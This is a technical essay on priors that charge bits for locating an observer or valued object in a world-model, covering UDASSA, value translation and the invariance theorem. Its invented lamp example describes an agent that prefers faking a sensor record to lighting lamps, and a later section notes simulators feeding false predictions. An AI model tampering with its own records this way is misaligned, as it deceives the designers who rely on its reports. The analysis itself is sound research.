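# Reference-machine dependence and uncomputability as objections to locating-cost priors over bridge rules

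## Bridge rules and priors that charge for location

A bridge rule is a function that connects a model of a world to someone or something in that world. The world-model is a program or theory that generates the world's states, such as the positions of particles, the values of fields, or the shades of cells in a grid. It does not specify where an agent is in the world or what matters to that agent. A bridge rule adds this information. An observer bridge maps the world-model's states to an agent's observations, and a value bridge maps them to the quantities the agent values, such as the temperature of a room.

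Many bridge rules usually fit the same evidence, so an agent that reasons with probabilities needs a prior over them, a set of weights assigned before it sees the evidence. One proposal, which grew out of mailing-list discussions in the late 1990s, gives longer bridge rules less weight. Each rule is written as a computer program that picks out the observer or object inside the world-model. The rule's locating cost is the number of bits in the shortest such program, and each bit halves the rule's weight. The resulting weighting is called a locating-cost prior. The proposal assumes a language for writing the programs and some way of knowing which program is the shortest.

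### Why a world-model needs a bridge

Physics describes the world in terms of particles and fields, but an agent's evidence arrives in some other format, such as a stream of pixels. We can't derive anything about the pixels from the physics without specifying which particles make up the camera and which of their states count as red. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger 2020), a sequence of posts on how a reasoner could treat itself as part of the world it reasons about, illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai.

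Cai's evidence is a string of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta) in groups of four: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. Cai assumes that it is the black middle tile of a three-by-three grid, in which every tile is white, grey or black and changes according to the tiles next to it. The groups of four suggest four neighbours, which Cai takes to be listed in the order south, west, north, east. Cai still doesn't know which laws the tiles obey or how their shades turn into colours, and the evidence bears only on the two together.

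Bensinger's Hypothesis A has a uniform bridge, on which black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta. The northern neighbour has so far looked yellow, yellow, cyan, yellow, so under A the northern tile must have turned black for one step and then white again. A needs awkward laws to account for this. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile. Hypothesis B keeps only the swapping of grey and white. It explains the cyan reading with a special clause in the bridge, under which a grey tile to the north looks cyan, though grey tiles elsewhere look magenta.

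So A has the simpler bridge and B the simpler physics. Both account for everything Cai has seen, but they disagree about what it will see next, so the choice between them matters. Cai can't make that choice by considering only one kind of simplicity. If bridges can be arbitrarily complicated, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some rich experience. Allowing only the simplest bridges turns the physical world into a collection of objects shaped exactly like the agent's own mental states. Bensinger also considers building one bridge into the agent as an axiom, but rejects this because the designers are unsure how an agent's perceptions arise from its hardware. The agent therefore needs a way to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the laws.

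### Carrying a goal from one world-model to another

The same gap exists for goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents whose designers write the utility function, which scores states of the world, in terms of a particular "ontology", his word for a world-model. An agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers can define by the motion of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. The old utility function then can't be applied. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Resolving it requires value translation, which means rewriting a utility function made for one world-model in terms of another.

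His remedy is a value bridge. Suppose the utility function U is defined on the states of the old model, O₀, and φ is a function from the states of the new model, O₁, to those of O₀. Then the composition U∘φ gives each state of O₁ the utility of the corresponding state of O₀. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so that one new state can correspond to several old ones with various probabilities. To choose φ, he restricts himself to models with finitely many hidden states and compares their predictions. He translates a state from the new model into the old, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts. He runs the same comparison in the other direction, adds a comparison of the sensor readings that the two models predict, and searches for the φ and the map from O₀ back to O₁ that together minimize the total mismatch.

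De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program, a simple hill-climbing search, found several local optima. The best of ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones (0.503 to 0.496). Composed with the old utility function, this map gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope.

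A corridor is an easy case. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. His criterion scores a map by fit alone, with no penalty for length, which works when few maps fit well. In a detailed physical model, however, a great many functions of the particles will agree with the old utility function on every state the agent has met so far, so they can't be ranked by fit.

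Defining the goal on the agent's own percepts avoids the problem, because the set of possible percepts stays the same when the world-model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, for which the signal is only a proxy, and the agent may seek to manipulate the machinery that produces the signal.

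### Counting bits

The definitions behind a locating-cost prior come from algorithmic information theory. A universal machine is an idealised computer, with unlimited memory and time, that can carry out any computation given the right program. It is in effect a general-purpose programming language. The reference machine is whichever universal machine we choose. Its programs are strings of bits, and by convention no complete program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program stops.

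The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has a K of about a million, because very few such strings can be produced by a program much shorter than the string. The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine is given y as input.

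Now feed the machine random bits, one coin toss at a time. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). Ray Solomonoff's universal prior gives every program exactly this weight, and an object's weight is the sum over all the programs that output it:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs x.

The shortest program contributes the largest term, 2^(−K(x)), and the full sum is larger by at most a constant factor, so people often say loosely that the universal prior of x is 2^(−K(x)). Each reference machine has its own universal prior.

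For a world-model w and a bridge rule b, the locating cost is K(b | w), the number of bits it takes to state the bridge once the world-model is there. A complete hypothesis about what an agent will observe has to state both, so its length is

L(w, b) = K(w) + K(b | w),

and its prior weight is proportional to 2^(−L(w, b)). (Strictly, this sum matches the complexity of the pair only up to a small correction, at most logarithmic in K(w).) The formula gives Cai what it lacked, a common currency for laws and bridges. Suppose, with figures made up for the purpose, that the laws of Hypothesis B are 30 bits shorter than those of A, and that the special clause for northern greys adds 12 bits to its bridge. B is then 18 bits shorter overall, and the prior favours it by 2^18, or about 262,000 to one.

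When two bridges belong to the same world-model, K(w) cancels and only the locating costs count. If b₁ costs D bits less than b₂, the odds are

2^(−K(b₁ | w)) / 2^(−K(b₂ | w)) = 2^D.

A ten-bit difference in length gives the shorter bridge prior odds of about a thousand to one. Bayesian updating multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data. The odds therefore become even once the longer bridge has given the observations about a thousand times the probability that the shorter one did. If both have given them the same probability, the odds stay at 2^D however much data there is.

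The split into world and bridge is an assumption. The shortest program for a given stream of observations need not first generate a world and then read off the observer's part of it. It might use some of the same bits for both jobs, or produce the observations in a way nobody has thought of. A locating-cost prior over bridge rules can stipulate the two-part form, but someone who wants to derive the prior from the universal prior over observations has to argue for that form.

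There are also two things an agent can do with the weights. It can pick the bridge with the lowest locating cost and discard the others, or it can keep every bridge that fits the evidence and average over them. For values, averaging means scoring a state s by

V(s) = Σ P(b) × U_b(s),

where P(b) is the weight of bridge b after normalisation and U_b is the utility function that b delivers. With two bridges one bit apart, picking hands the shorter one the whole decision, while averaging leaves the longer one a third of the weight. A miscount of one bit can thus overturn a pick, where it would only shift an average.

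Under averaging, a bridge with a minute weight can still dominate the sum if its utilities are enormous, so the result depends on how the different U_b are scaled relative to each other. Also, about a million distinct bridges, each 20 bits longer than some rival, together carry as much weight as the rival. If those million all agree about a decision, they will have much more influence under averaging than under picking a single bridge.

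### UDASSA

The best-known locating-cost prior, UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), concerns observers. It originated with Wei Dai, a computer engineer, on a mailing list devoted to theories on which all possible universes exist. In a January 1999 post, *consciousness based on information or computation?*, Dai (1999) asked readers to suppose that minds are computations. Two computers that independently run the same artificial mind should then contribute twice as much to the total "measure" of conscious experience as one. But how much does a second computer contribute if it merely copies the state of the first after every step? Answering this requires a rule for how much each experience counts.

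Two weeks later, in a reply to the thread, Hal Finney (1999) described an obstacle that any such rule faces. A trivial program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually print every finite pattern, including one that matches your mind in every detail. Because this program is very short, a prior based on its length alone would suggest that you are probably a by-product of counting. Adding a locating cost blocks this inference. A second program has to specify where in the output your mind is, and the address of the right number is about as long as the number itself. The locating cost is therefore about as large as a full description of your mind, even though the counting program is short.

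Finney (2005) gave the standard statement of the view in *UD + ASSA* and later expanded it into *Summary of UDASSA*. An observer-moment is a slice of conscious experience so thin that nothing perceptible changes within it. Its measure is the weight that the universal prior assigns to it when it is written as a string of bits. Under the self-selection assumption, you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure. Finney strongly suspected that, for observers like us, most of the measure comes from programs in two parts, one that generates a universe in which observers evolve and one that selects an observer from it. He reasoned that the two parts together can be much shorter than a program with a complete observer written into it. This is plausible, but it compares the two-part program with only one alternative.

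Much of the attraction lies in the universal prior itself. Finney stressed that it is "dominant", meaning that, up to a constant factor, it gives every object at least as much weight as any rival distribution in a very broad class, including the universal priors of other machines. He thought this made it perhaps the only natural choice for someone with no information. GreaterWrong's *UDASSA* page applies the same property to rival assumptions about which observer you are, stating that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any such rival has a bound that depends only on the rival's complexity.

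A locating-cost prior can also handle infinite universes. If infinitely many copies of you exist, you cannot spread your credence evenly over them, because infinitely many equal credences cannot sum to one. A locating-cost prior gives less weight to copies at remote addresses, which need longer descriptions, so the total stays finite. The wiki page *UDASSA*, on Issa Rice's site, describes this as an advantage over using complexity to choose a universe and then weighting all the observer-moments in it equally.

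Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, also claims eight predictions, including that the laws of physics should fit into a fairly short program, that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, and that there should not be vastly more aliens than humans. Any simplicity prior over physics would yield the prediction about short laws. The prediction about size depends more on the penalty for location, since an address in a larger universe generally takes more bits.

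A prior that penalizes the bits needed to specify a location has an implausible consequence. Two people on Earth live under the same laws, but one may be nearer to a landmark from which the shortest description starts. If that makes the person's description k bits shorter, they have 2^k times the measure of the other, although neither would notice any difference. Rice's page, which is broadly sympathetic, says that this "sounds pretty crazy".

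Dai himself gave up the view for a different reason. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a fair ten-sided die has landed on 0. If it has, he makes 90 copies of you before you answer. If the outcomes are treated as ten equally weighted universes, one contains 91 of you and the other nine contain one each, so you should think it 91 per cent likely that the die shows 0. But Dai would answer that it does not, because that answer supports his family in nine universes out of ten. Dai concludes that the measure of the outcomes one cares about should guide a choice, and that the measure of one's own observer-moments can be ignored.

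Dai's argument counts against weighting observers in decisions, but it is compatible with priors of the same form over value bridges. In that case, the agent already cares about something, and the open question is which part of the new world-model corresponds to it.

### An agent that values lit lamps

In an invented example, an agent looks after a building and values lit lamps. Its designers defined its utility as the number of lamps that are on, using a world-model that had lamps among its basic objects. The agent then adopts a world-model made of particles and fields, in which no variable stands for a lamp, so it needs a bridge rule to translate its goal into the new model.

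Bridge A is a program that finds the lamps among the particles and counts those that give off light. Its locating cost is 130 bits. Bridge B is a program that finds the agent's own sensor record, a block of memory in which the camera software notes how many lamps are on, and reads off the number. Its locating cost is 110 bits. Both fit all past data, because the lamps and the record agreed on every occasion for which the agent has a utility from the old model. The evidence therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the agent's preference between them depends only on the prior. Since B's locating cost is 20 bits lower, the agent favours B by a factor of 2^20, or about a million to one.

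The two bridges can give different scores once the agent can write to its own memory. Suppose it compares lighting 100 lamps with leaving them all dark and entering "100" in the record. If it has picked B, it is indifferent between the two. If it averages over both bridges, lighting the lamps scores 100 under each, while the false entry scores 100 under B and nothing under A. Lighting the lamps then wins by about one ten-thousandth of a lamp, so the agent will choose the false entry if the electricity saved is worth more than that. A false entry of "101" beats lighting 100 lamps even if electricity is free. In effect, the agent has acquired a goal defined on its percepts, the kind de Blanc wanted to avoid, although its designers wrote a goal about lamps.

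All of this depends on the 20-bit difference between the bridges, and people who worked with such counts saw early on that they were open to question. *Computability of consciousness*, a mailing-list post from 1999, warned that on a suitably peculiar machine the writer's couch would map "very simply to Einstein's brain". Finney listed both of the main objections within a week of posting his statement of UDASSA, while still defending it. First, the number of bits in a description depends on the reference machine, so a machine with a short built-in instruction for finding lamps could give bridge A the shorter description. Second, no algorithm computes K for every input, so the agent has no general procedure for establishing that 130 and 110 are the true values.

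## How many bits it takes to locate an observer or an object

An address of b bits can distinguish 2^b items, so picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits. For one person among 100 billion, that is 36.5 bits, or 37 if we allow only whole bits. Some items have shorter addresses because their numbers follow a pattern (item 1,000,000,000 is easier to specify than most of its neighbours), but there are so few short programs that fewer than one item in a thousand can have an address more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N.

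### Addresses in space and time

Suppose we want to specify a place and a moment in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. The usual figures are an age of 13.8 billion years (4.35 × 10^17 seconds) and a radius of about 46.5 billion light years (4.4 × 10^26 metres), which gives a volume of 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres. We can divide this region coarsely, into cubic metres and seconds, or about as finely as physics gives us any reason to, into cells one Planck length across (1.6 × 10^−35 metres) and steps of one Planck time (5.4 × 10^−44 seconds).

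| What the address picks out | Number of alternatives | Bits (log₂) |
|---|---|---|
| A place, to the Planck length | 8.5 × 10^184 | 614.3 |
| A moment, to the Planck time | 8.1 × 10^60 | 202.3 |
| A place, to the cubic metre | 3.6 × 10^80 | 267.6 |
| A moment, to the second | 4.4 × 10^17 | 58.6 |

Adding the bits for place and time gives about 817 for a Planck-scale cell and about 326 for a cubic metre and a second. Errors in the inputs barely change these totals. Doubling the radius would add three bits and doubling the age would add one, while rounding the age up to 14 billion years adds a fiftieth of a bit. Treating the universe as having always had its present size overstates the total by about two bits, because it was smaller in the past. The total also leaves out the bits that tell the machine where the address ends. Stating the length of an 817-bit string takes up to 20 more bits.

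Larger and longer-lasting targets take fewer bits to locate. Doubling a target's width saves three bits, and doubling its duration saves one. Finney inferred that if people ever miniaturise or speed up human minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves among them, unless such minds are numerous enough to compensate. A mind a thousand times smaller in each direction and a thousand times faster takes 40 more bits to locate, so about a trillion of them would together have the same weight as one mind of ordinary size and speed.

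### Coordinates or descriptions

An address can also name a kind of thing and give a number, as in "the nth star". Hutter (2009) locates a human observer this way in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He sorts all the stars that have ever existed by date of creation and estimates that there are about 3 × 10^22, so the Sun's number takes 75 bits. Identifying Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits and identifying a person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter adds that giving the observer's coordinates would take more bits, though still very few.

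The 111 bits cover only the numbers. The program also has to recognise stars, planets and people in the output of the world-model, and put them in order. If a kind C has N members, pointing at one of them costs roughly

log₂ N + K(C | w),

where K(C | w) is the length of the shortest program that recognises members of C. Set against 326 bits for a cubic metre and a second, Hutter's scheme is cheaper only if all the recognising and sorting takes fewer than 215 bits, about the length of 27 typed characters. That might be enough to define a star as a dense, hot lump of matter, but it is hard to believe that it would also cover "human being" in the vocabulary of particles and fields.

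We can mix the two methods. We might find the Sun and Earth by number (78 bits), then give a square metre of the Earth's surface (49 bits) and a second since the planet formed (57 bits). This comes to 184 bits, 142 fewer than full coordinates, and requires no definition of a person. The mixed method is shorter overall only if specifying how to recognise stars and planets takes fewer than 142 bits.

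A rare thing in a vast world can have a short description, because the description only has to distinguish it from the world's other contents. A comment under the online discussion *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* describes a world with one human among an enormous number of paperclips. "The thing that isn't a paperclip" locates the human, and the description stays just as short if more paperclips are added. The comment also describes a universe with one copy of everything, which helps no more in locating you than Finney's counting program does. The short description in the paperclip world is a little worrying where values are concerned, because it picks out the right object but expresses almost nothing about what a human is. It would also fail if the world contained another object that wasn't a paperclip, such as a stapler.

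The number n in "the nth thing" can also take fewer than log₂ N bits. Finney predicted that the entire future should not contain vastly more people than are alive today, since each person is harder to pick out of a larger population. That follows if every person's number has the same length, but a program can write small numbers with fewer bits than large ones. If we number people by date of birth, the ten-billionth person's number takes about 33 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends, however many people are born later.

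When an agent values every member of a kind, a description has the further advantage of needing no number. Suppose an agent values a hundred beehives in a field of 10,000 square metres. Coordinates for one hive take 326 bits. The other ninety-nine take only about 8 bits each, because the field is small and the order of the list doesn't matter, so the whole list takes about 1,100 bits. A program that recognises beehives is the simpler bridge if it is shorter than that. It also covers hives built next year, which the list omits.

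### The frame of reference

Coordinates mean nothing without a frame, which consists of an origin, a set of directions, units, and a way to compare times at distant places. In Bensinger's example, Cai needed only a small frame, the convention that its four colours came in the order south, west, north, east. A world-model that stores its states in a numbered array supplies a frame without extra bits. But another program might generate the same physics with the cells numbered differently, and the laws of physics do not single out a place or a direction. If the world-model comes without a frame, the bridge has to build one from landmarks, which it has to find by description. So even a pointer made of coordinates usually contains a description.

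An infinite universe has no finite N to take the logarithm of. Levin (2025), in *Assumptions of randomness in cosmology models*, discusses the matching problem for probabilities: an infinite space has no uniform distribution, so there is no even-handed way to choose a random place in it. He suggests designating the observer first and then building the infinite universe around her, which gives what topologists call a pointed space, a space with one point marked in advance. In Levin's view, the choice of observer is as much a part of a complete model as the state of the rest of the universe.

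If the observer is at the origin, specifying her location takes no bits. I doubt that this saves many bits overall. If a program starts from a simple Big Bang, nothing places her at its origin. A program that starts from her has to extend the world outwards and, as Levin notes, back through her whole past.

The address contains less of the information, and the surroundings contain more. A locating-cost prior can instead measure distances from a landmark with no upper limit, using about three more bits each time the distance doubles.

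### Location as part of a theory's length

Hutter uses these costs to judge theories of everything. A complete theory, in his sense, consists of two programs. The program q generates the universe, and the program s extracts an observer's data from it, much as a camera records part of a scene, so s contains the observer's position, orientation and powers of perception. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations made so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

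Length(q) + Length(s).

This is the sum of world-model and bridge again, with the observer's location counted in s. It explains why a bigger world isn't automatically a better theory. Hutter considers a multiverse that runs every possible program. It contains our universe, and q is short, but s must also specify which program generates our universe, so the total is slightly longer than for an ordinary theory of our universe alone.

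For realistic theories, the address is a small part of the total. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. His 111-bit address is less than one per cent of even the shorter figure. Moving from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred model adds three bits to specify which planet we are on, but the simpler astronomy easily saves more than that.

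The rest of s is harder to estimate, because it has to convert a description of particles into the format of the observations. Rough guesses from the early discussions of UDASSA put the extraction program at under 1,000 bits, and the world-model and extraction program together at tens of thousands. Both are tiny compared with a direct transcript. *Information content of the brain*, a mailing-list post, estimates that a bare record of one brain's successive states over a lifetime would take about 10^39 bits, though a program that simulated the brain would need fewer.

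### Shared costs cancel

Two theories often leave the same observations unexplained. Hutter points out that the bits needed to list those observations add the same constant to both theories, so we can omit them from the comparison. He illustrates this with the astronomical tables available in 1600. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred model would be better exactly when

Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G),

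where G stands for the Earth-centred model and H for the Sun-centred one. The left side is what the simpler astronomy saves, and the right side is the extra cost of converting its output into the sky as we see it from Earth. Neither side depends on how long the programs are in total.

The same holds for bridges. Suppose two bridges begin with the same address a and then apply different reading rules, r₁ and r₂. Up to small corrections, each has a locating cost of K(a | w) + K(r | a, w), and the first term cancels when we compare them. Suppose a room's address takes 326 bits, a rule for reading its air temperature takes 40 more, and a rule for reading the thermometer on its wall takes 43. (The last two figures are invented.) The totals are 366 and 369 bits, so the odds are 2^3, or eight to one, in favour of the air. A 50-bit error in the room's address would leave these odds unchanged, but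 underestimating the rule for the air by four bits would be enough to reverse them.

When we compare two bridges, only the bits they share cancel. If the thermometer's bridge had to pick out one cubic millimetre of a cubic metre by coordinates, it alone would need about 30 more bits. Still, two bridges can differ by only a few bits when their totals run to hundreds, and we have to compare that difference, not the totals, with any change caused by switching reference machines.

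### The many-worlds objection

Quantum mechanics could make the address enormously longer. Under the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in a different world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, 2002), so an address has to specify a branch as well as a place and a time. If the universe split in two only once every nanosecond, its history would contain about 4 × 10^26 splits, and specifying one branch would take as many bits. Writing out a single moment of someone's experience would take far fewer bits, even if it filled a billion bytes. Nearly all of the observer's weight would then come from programs that write out the experience directly, and almost none from programs that simulate physics and locate the observer within it.

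Finney raised this objection on the everything-list, the mailing list where UDASSA took shape, and credited Dai with having noticed it first. He offered two answers, but found none of the possible solutions "terribly attractive". We might exist in a large share of the branches, so an address need not single out one of them. Or many-worlds might be false, and each quantum event might have just one outcome. Finney argued that the outcomes then couldn't be truly random, because the program would otherwise have to contain a random bit for each of them. A short pseudo-random generator would have to produce them all, and its seed would determine everything that has happened since the Big Bang, including who was born.

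A milder version of the first answer seems enough to remove most of the bits needed to locate an observer. If M out of 2^n equally weighted branches contain exactly the same observer-moment, the universal prior sums over their addresses, which together weigh as much as a single address of n − log₂ M bits. A quantum event in a distant galaxy that leaves no trace in the observer doubles both the number of branches and M, so the effective address length stays the same. This works only if we sum over programs rather than pick the single shortest one.

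Events that do leave a trace still take bits to specify, and new ones keep occurring. A comment under *What happens if the branch "you" are in gets cancelled with another* contrasts this with a deterministic universe, where once you learn which room you are in, you have nothing more to learn about your location. Under many-worlds, each observed outcome tells you more about which branch you are in. But a theory with truly random outcomes also needs extra bits. Hutter adds |log₂ P| bits to the length of a probabilistic theory, where P is the probability it assigned to the actual observations. For n fair quantum coin tosses, this comes to n bits, the same as an address for one of 2^n branches.

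When the outcomes are not equally likely, the match requires each branch's weight to equal its Born probability, the frequency that quantum mechanics predicts for that outcome. Counting branches equally would give different weights. *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* treats recovering the Born probabilities as a test of the whole approach and leaves the result open.

Much of this doesn't matter when choosing between bridge rules within one world-model. The air in the room and the thermometer on its wall are in the same branch, so the branch's address cancels when the two are compared, even if it is 10^26 bits long.

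### When a simulation has the shorter bridge

Cancellation doesn't help against a rival hypothesis that points somewhere else. One such rival is that the observer is being simulated. Under the ordinary hypothesis, the bridge rule must specify this observer's location in all of space and time. Under the rival, intelligent beings in some other simple universe run simulations and write the results to a conspicuous place, so the bridge rule only needs to specify that place and which simulation to read. If the beings simulate only observers whose decisions matter a great deal, there may be few simulations to choose from.

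Suppose, using invented figures, that the ordinary address takes 326 bits, while the rival takes 100 bits to find the output, 30 to choose among a billion simulations, and 50 for a longer set of basic laws. The rival's total is 180 bits, which is 146 bits shorter, so the prior gives it 2^146 times as much weight. AI safety researchers discuss this case because the simulators could supply accurate predictions until some crucial moment and then false ones. At least one of these researchers thinks an advantage of 2^100 or more is a serious possibility. Nobody has derived such a figure, which depends on how common simulators are, what they choose to simulate and how conspicuous they make the results.

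One proposed repair penalizes bits in the bridge less. It draws the world-model from the universal prior but the bridge from a distribution over finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states and a table of rules for moving between them. The number of states is typically very large and the table is random. Most bridges are therefore long, so a simulation gains little by having a short one. According to the proposal, a world-model can't avoid the penalty for specifying a program by running every computation and leaving the bridge to choose the right one. A random automaton with m states has a chance of only about m^(−n) of containing the n particular rules needed to pick out an n-bit program, which is much less than the 2^(−n) that the program would have had in the world-model. The repaired prior differs from the original only by a constant factor, but the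 simulation's advantage is also only a constant factor.

Sceptics of UDASSA also object more generally that nobody knows which extraction programs are the shortest. Its supporters compare the few programs they think of, but the prior includes all of them. Suppose some place has an address identical to the code of the world-model. A short instruction to reuse that code as an address would locate the place in perhaps 20 bits, however long the address was, and give it far more weight than its neighbours. Each total in this section measures one way of locating something, with some parts left out, and a different program could be shorter.

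## The invariance theorem and the size of its constant

Every bit count so far depends on a reference machine that hasn't been specified, and a different machine would give different counts. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which limits how far the counts can differ. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the 1960s, and its proof takes only a few lines. But the limit is a constant that can be much larger than the difference in bit count between two bridge rules.

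### The theorem and its proof

Take two universal machines, U and V, and write K_U and K_V for Kolmogorov complexity as counted on each. According to the theorem, there is a number c₁ such that, for every object x and every input y,

K_U(x | y) ≤ K_V(x | y) + c₁.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes one machine run another machine's programs. Since U is universal, it has an interpreter for V. Let c₁ be the length of the shortest one. The shortest V-program for x has K_V(x | y) bits. If this program is placed after the interpreter, U runs the interpreter on it and outputs x. The combined program has K_V(x | y) + c₁ bits, so the shortest U-program for x can't be longer than that. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (Delahaye and Zenil, 2008) describes the same step as chaining the two programs together. The interpreter is the same for every x, so c₁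 doesn't depend on x.

Conversely, if V's shortest interpreter for U has c₂ bits, then K_V(x | y) ≤ K_U(x | y) + c₂. Moving from U to V can therefore lower a complexity by at most c₁ bits and raise it by at most c₂. The larger of these two numbers is the invariance constant for the pair.

Prior weights obey a matching rule. Every V-program for x has a counterpart on U that is c₁ bits longer and so has 2^(−c₁) times the weight. Adding these up gives

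m_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c₁) × m_V(x),

which is the dominance that Finney admired in the universal prior. How much the guarantee is worth depends on c₁. With an interpreter of 10 bits, U gives x at least a thousandth of the weight that V does. With one of 200 bits, U may give it as little as 6 × 10^(−61) of that weight.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that a universal machine only simulates whichever machine its input encodes. Two universal machines that use the same code for other machines therefore assign the same complexity to everything, even if they work differently inside. Choosing a reference machine thus amounts to choosing an encoding, and Rathmanner and Hutter regard this choice as one of the field's outstanding problems.

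### The order of the quantifiers

With the machines fixed first, the theorem reads:

For any machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x, |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

If we fix the string first, we get a much less comforting statement, which is also true:

For any string x and any number n there are machines U and V such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| > n.

Sterkenburg (2026) draws attention to this difference in *Solomonoff Induction*. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer stretches of a sequence, the two complexities per symbol converge, because the constant stays the same while the length grows. A constant of 5,000 bits makes a difference of at most 0.005 bits per symbol over a million symbols. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, Sterkenburg writes that the gap "can be literally anything", and so can the ratio between the weights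 that the two universal priors assign to the sequence.

A bridge rule, like a particular finite sequence, has a fixed length. The bridge that counts lit lamps, for example, doesn't grow as the agent gathers data, so the constant never becomes negligible relative to the bridge's length. For any two given machines, a single bound covers every bridge, but we have to know how large it is.

### From totals to differences

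The theorem concerns the complexity of one object, while a locating-cost prior compares two. Suppose bridge b₁ leads bridge b₂ by D bits on machine U, meaning that

D = K_U(b₂ | w) − K_U(b₁ | w).

When we switch to V, each cost moves by its own amount, somewhere between −c₁ and +c₂. The lead shrinks most if b₂ falls by c₁ while b₁ rises by c₂, and it grows most if the opposite happens. So the lead on V satisfies

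D − (c₁ + c₂) ≤ K_V(b₂ | w) − K_V(b₁ | w) ≤ D + (c₁ + c₂).

The theorem guarantees that b₁ still ranks first if D exceeds c₁ + c₂, but not otherwise. The difference can change by up to the sum of the two interpreter lengths, which can be twice the most that either cost alone can change.

In the lamp example, the bridge to the sensor record (110 bits) is 20 bits shorter than the bridge to the lamps (130 bits). Suppose the interpreter in each direction is 200 bits long. Each bridge's length can then differ by up to 200 bits on the other machine, so the record bridge could be anywhere from 380 bits longer than the lamp bridge to 420 bits shorter. The range is slightly narrower because no program has a negative length. The record bridge must be between 0 and 310 bits long and the lamp bridge between 0 and 330, so the record bridge can be at most 310 bits longer or 330 bits shorter, which still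 allows either bridge to be overwhelmingly favoured.

For some pairs of machines the bound is almost exact. Suppose V first reads one bit. If the bit is 1, V runs a stored copy of the 130-bit lamp program, and if it is 0, V treats the remaining bits as U would. V is still universal. On V the lamp bridge takes 1 bit and the record bridge takes 111, so the record's lead falls to −110. The bound allows it to fall to slightly below −111, because c₂ is 1 (a single 0 makes V act as U) and c₁ is slightly more than 130 (an interpreter for V has to include the stored program). Delahaye and Zenil describe this as burying the complexity of a program inside the machine, and they note that for any two strings of different complexity, some universal machine reverses their order.

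These calculations assume that both machines receive the world-model in a form they can use. If the world-model is a program written for U, V needs either a translated copy, whose length counts toward K(w), or an interpreter to run the original. In either case, the length is the same for both bridges.

### Only finitely wrong

Defenders of the universal prior often consider agreement up to a constant factor good enough. If you prefer a different machine, they argue, my prior already gives some weight to programs that first make my machine emulate yours, so it falls short of your prior by at most a finite factor. Sceptics who discuss this "finite fudge factor" reply that a finite error can be arbitrarily large. For example, a planner who allows three months for a project that takes ten billion months has made a finite error.

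There is also no general reason to expect short interpreters, since universal machines can be as convoluted as we like. A machine with a long, arbitrary table of built-in programs is a good example. Sceptics also cite a machine that carries out a long list of useless instructions before it prints anything, but the extra steps don't affect the output, so they leave every complexity unchanged. People who reason with the universal prior tend to measure program length in something like Python or C++, but the theorem gives them no reason to prefer those languages.

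Whether a constant is small depends on what we compare it with. For predictions, a natural choice is the amount of evidence available. Thirty years of perception at ten megabytes per second comes to about 8 × 10^16 bits, and an interpreter of a few thousand bits is tiny by comparison. When two bridges fit all the evidence equally well, we have to compare the constant with D, the lead of one bridge over the other.

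### How long interpreters are

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that "reasonable" machines should give complexity estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's prior mathematically rigorous, likewise wanted a measure whose constants relative to other natural measures were at most a few hundred bits, but he didn't specify a machine that achieved this.

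The most careful measurements come from the computer scientist John Tromp, who wrote interpreters for some very small languages and counted every bit in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). The lambda calculus is a notation in which programs and data are both functions. In Tromp's binary version, 00 introduces a function definition, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of ones ending in a zero refers to a variable. His self-interpreter, a program that runs other programs written in its own language, reads this code bit by bit. If the first bit is 0, the next bit distinguishes a definition from an application, and the interpreter calls itself to read what follows. If the first bit is 1, it counts the ones to find the variable. The whole interpreter takes 210 bits, about as much as 26 typed characters.

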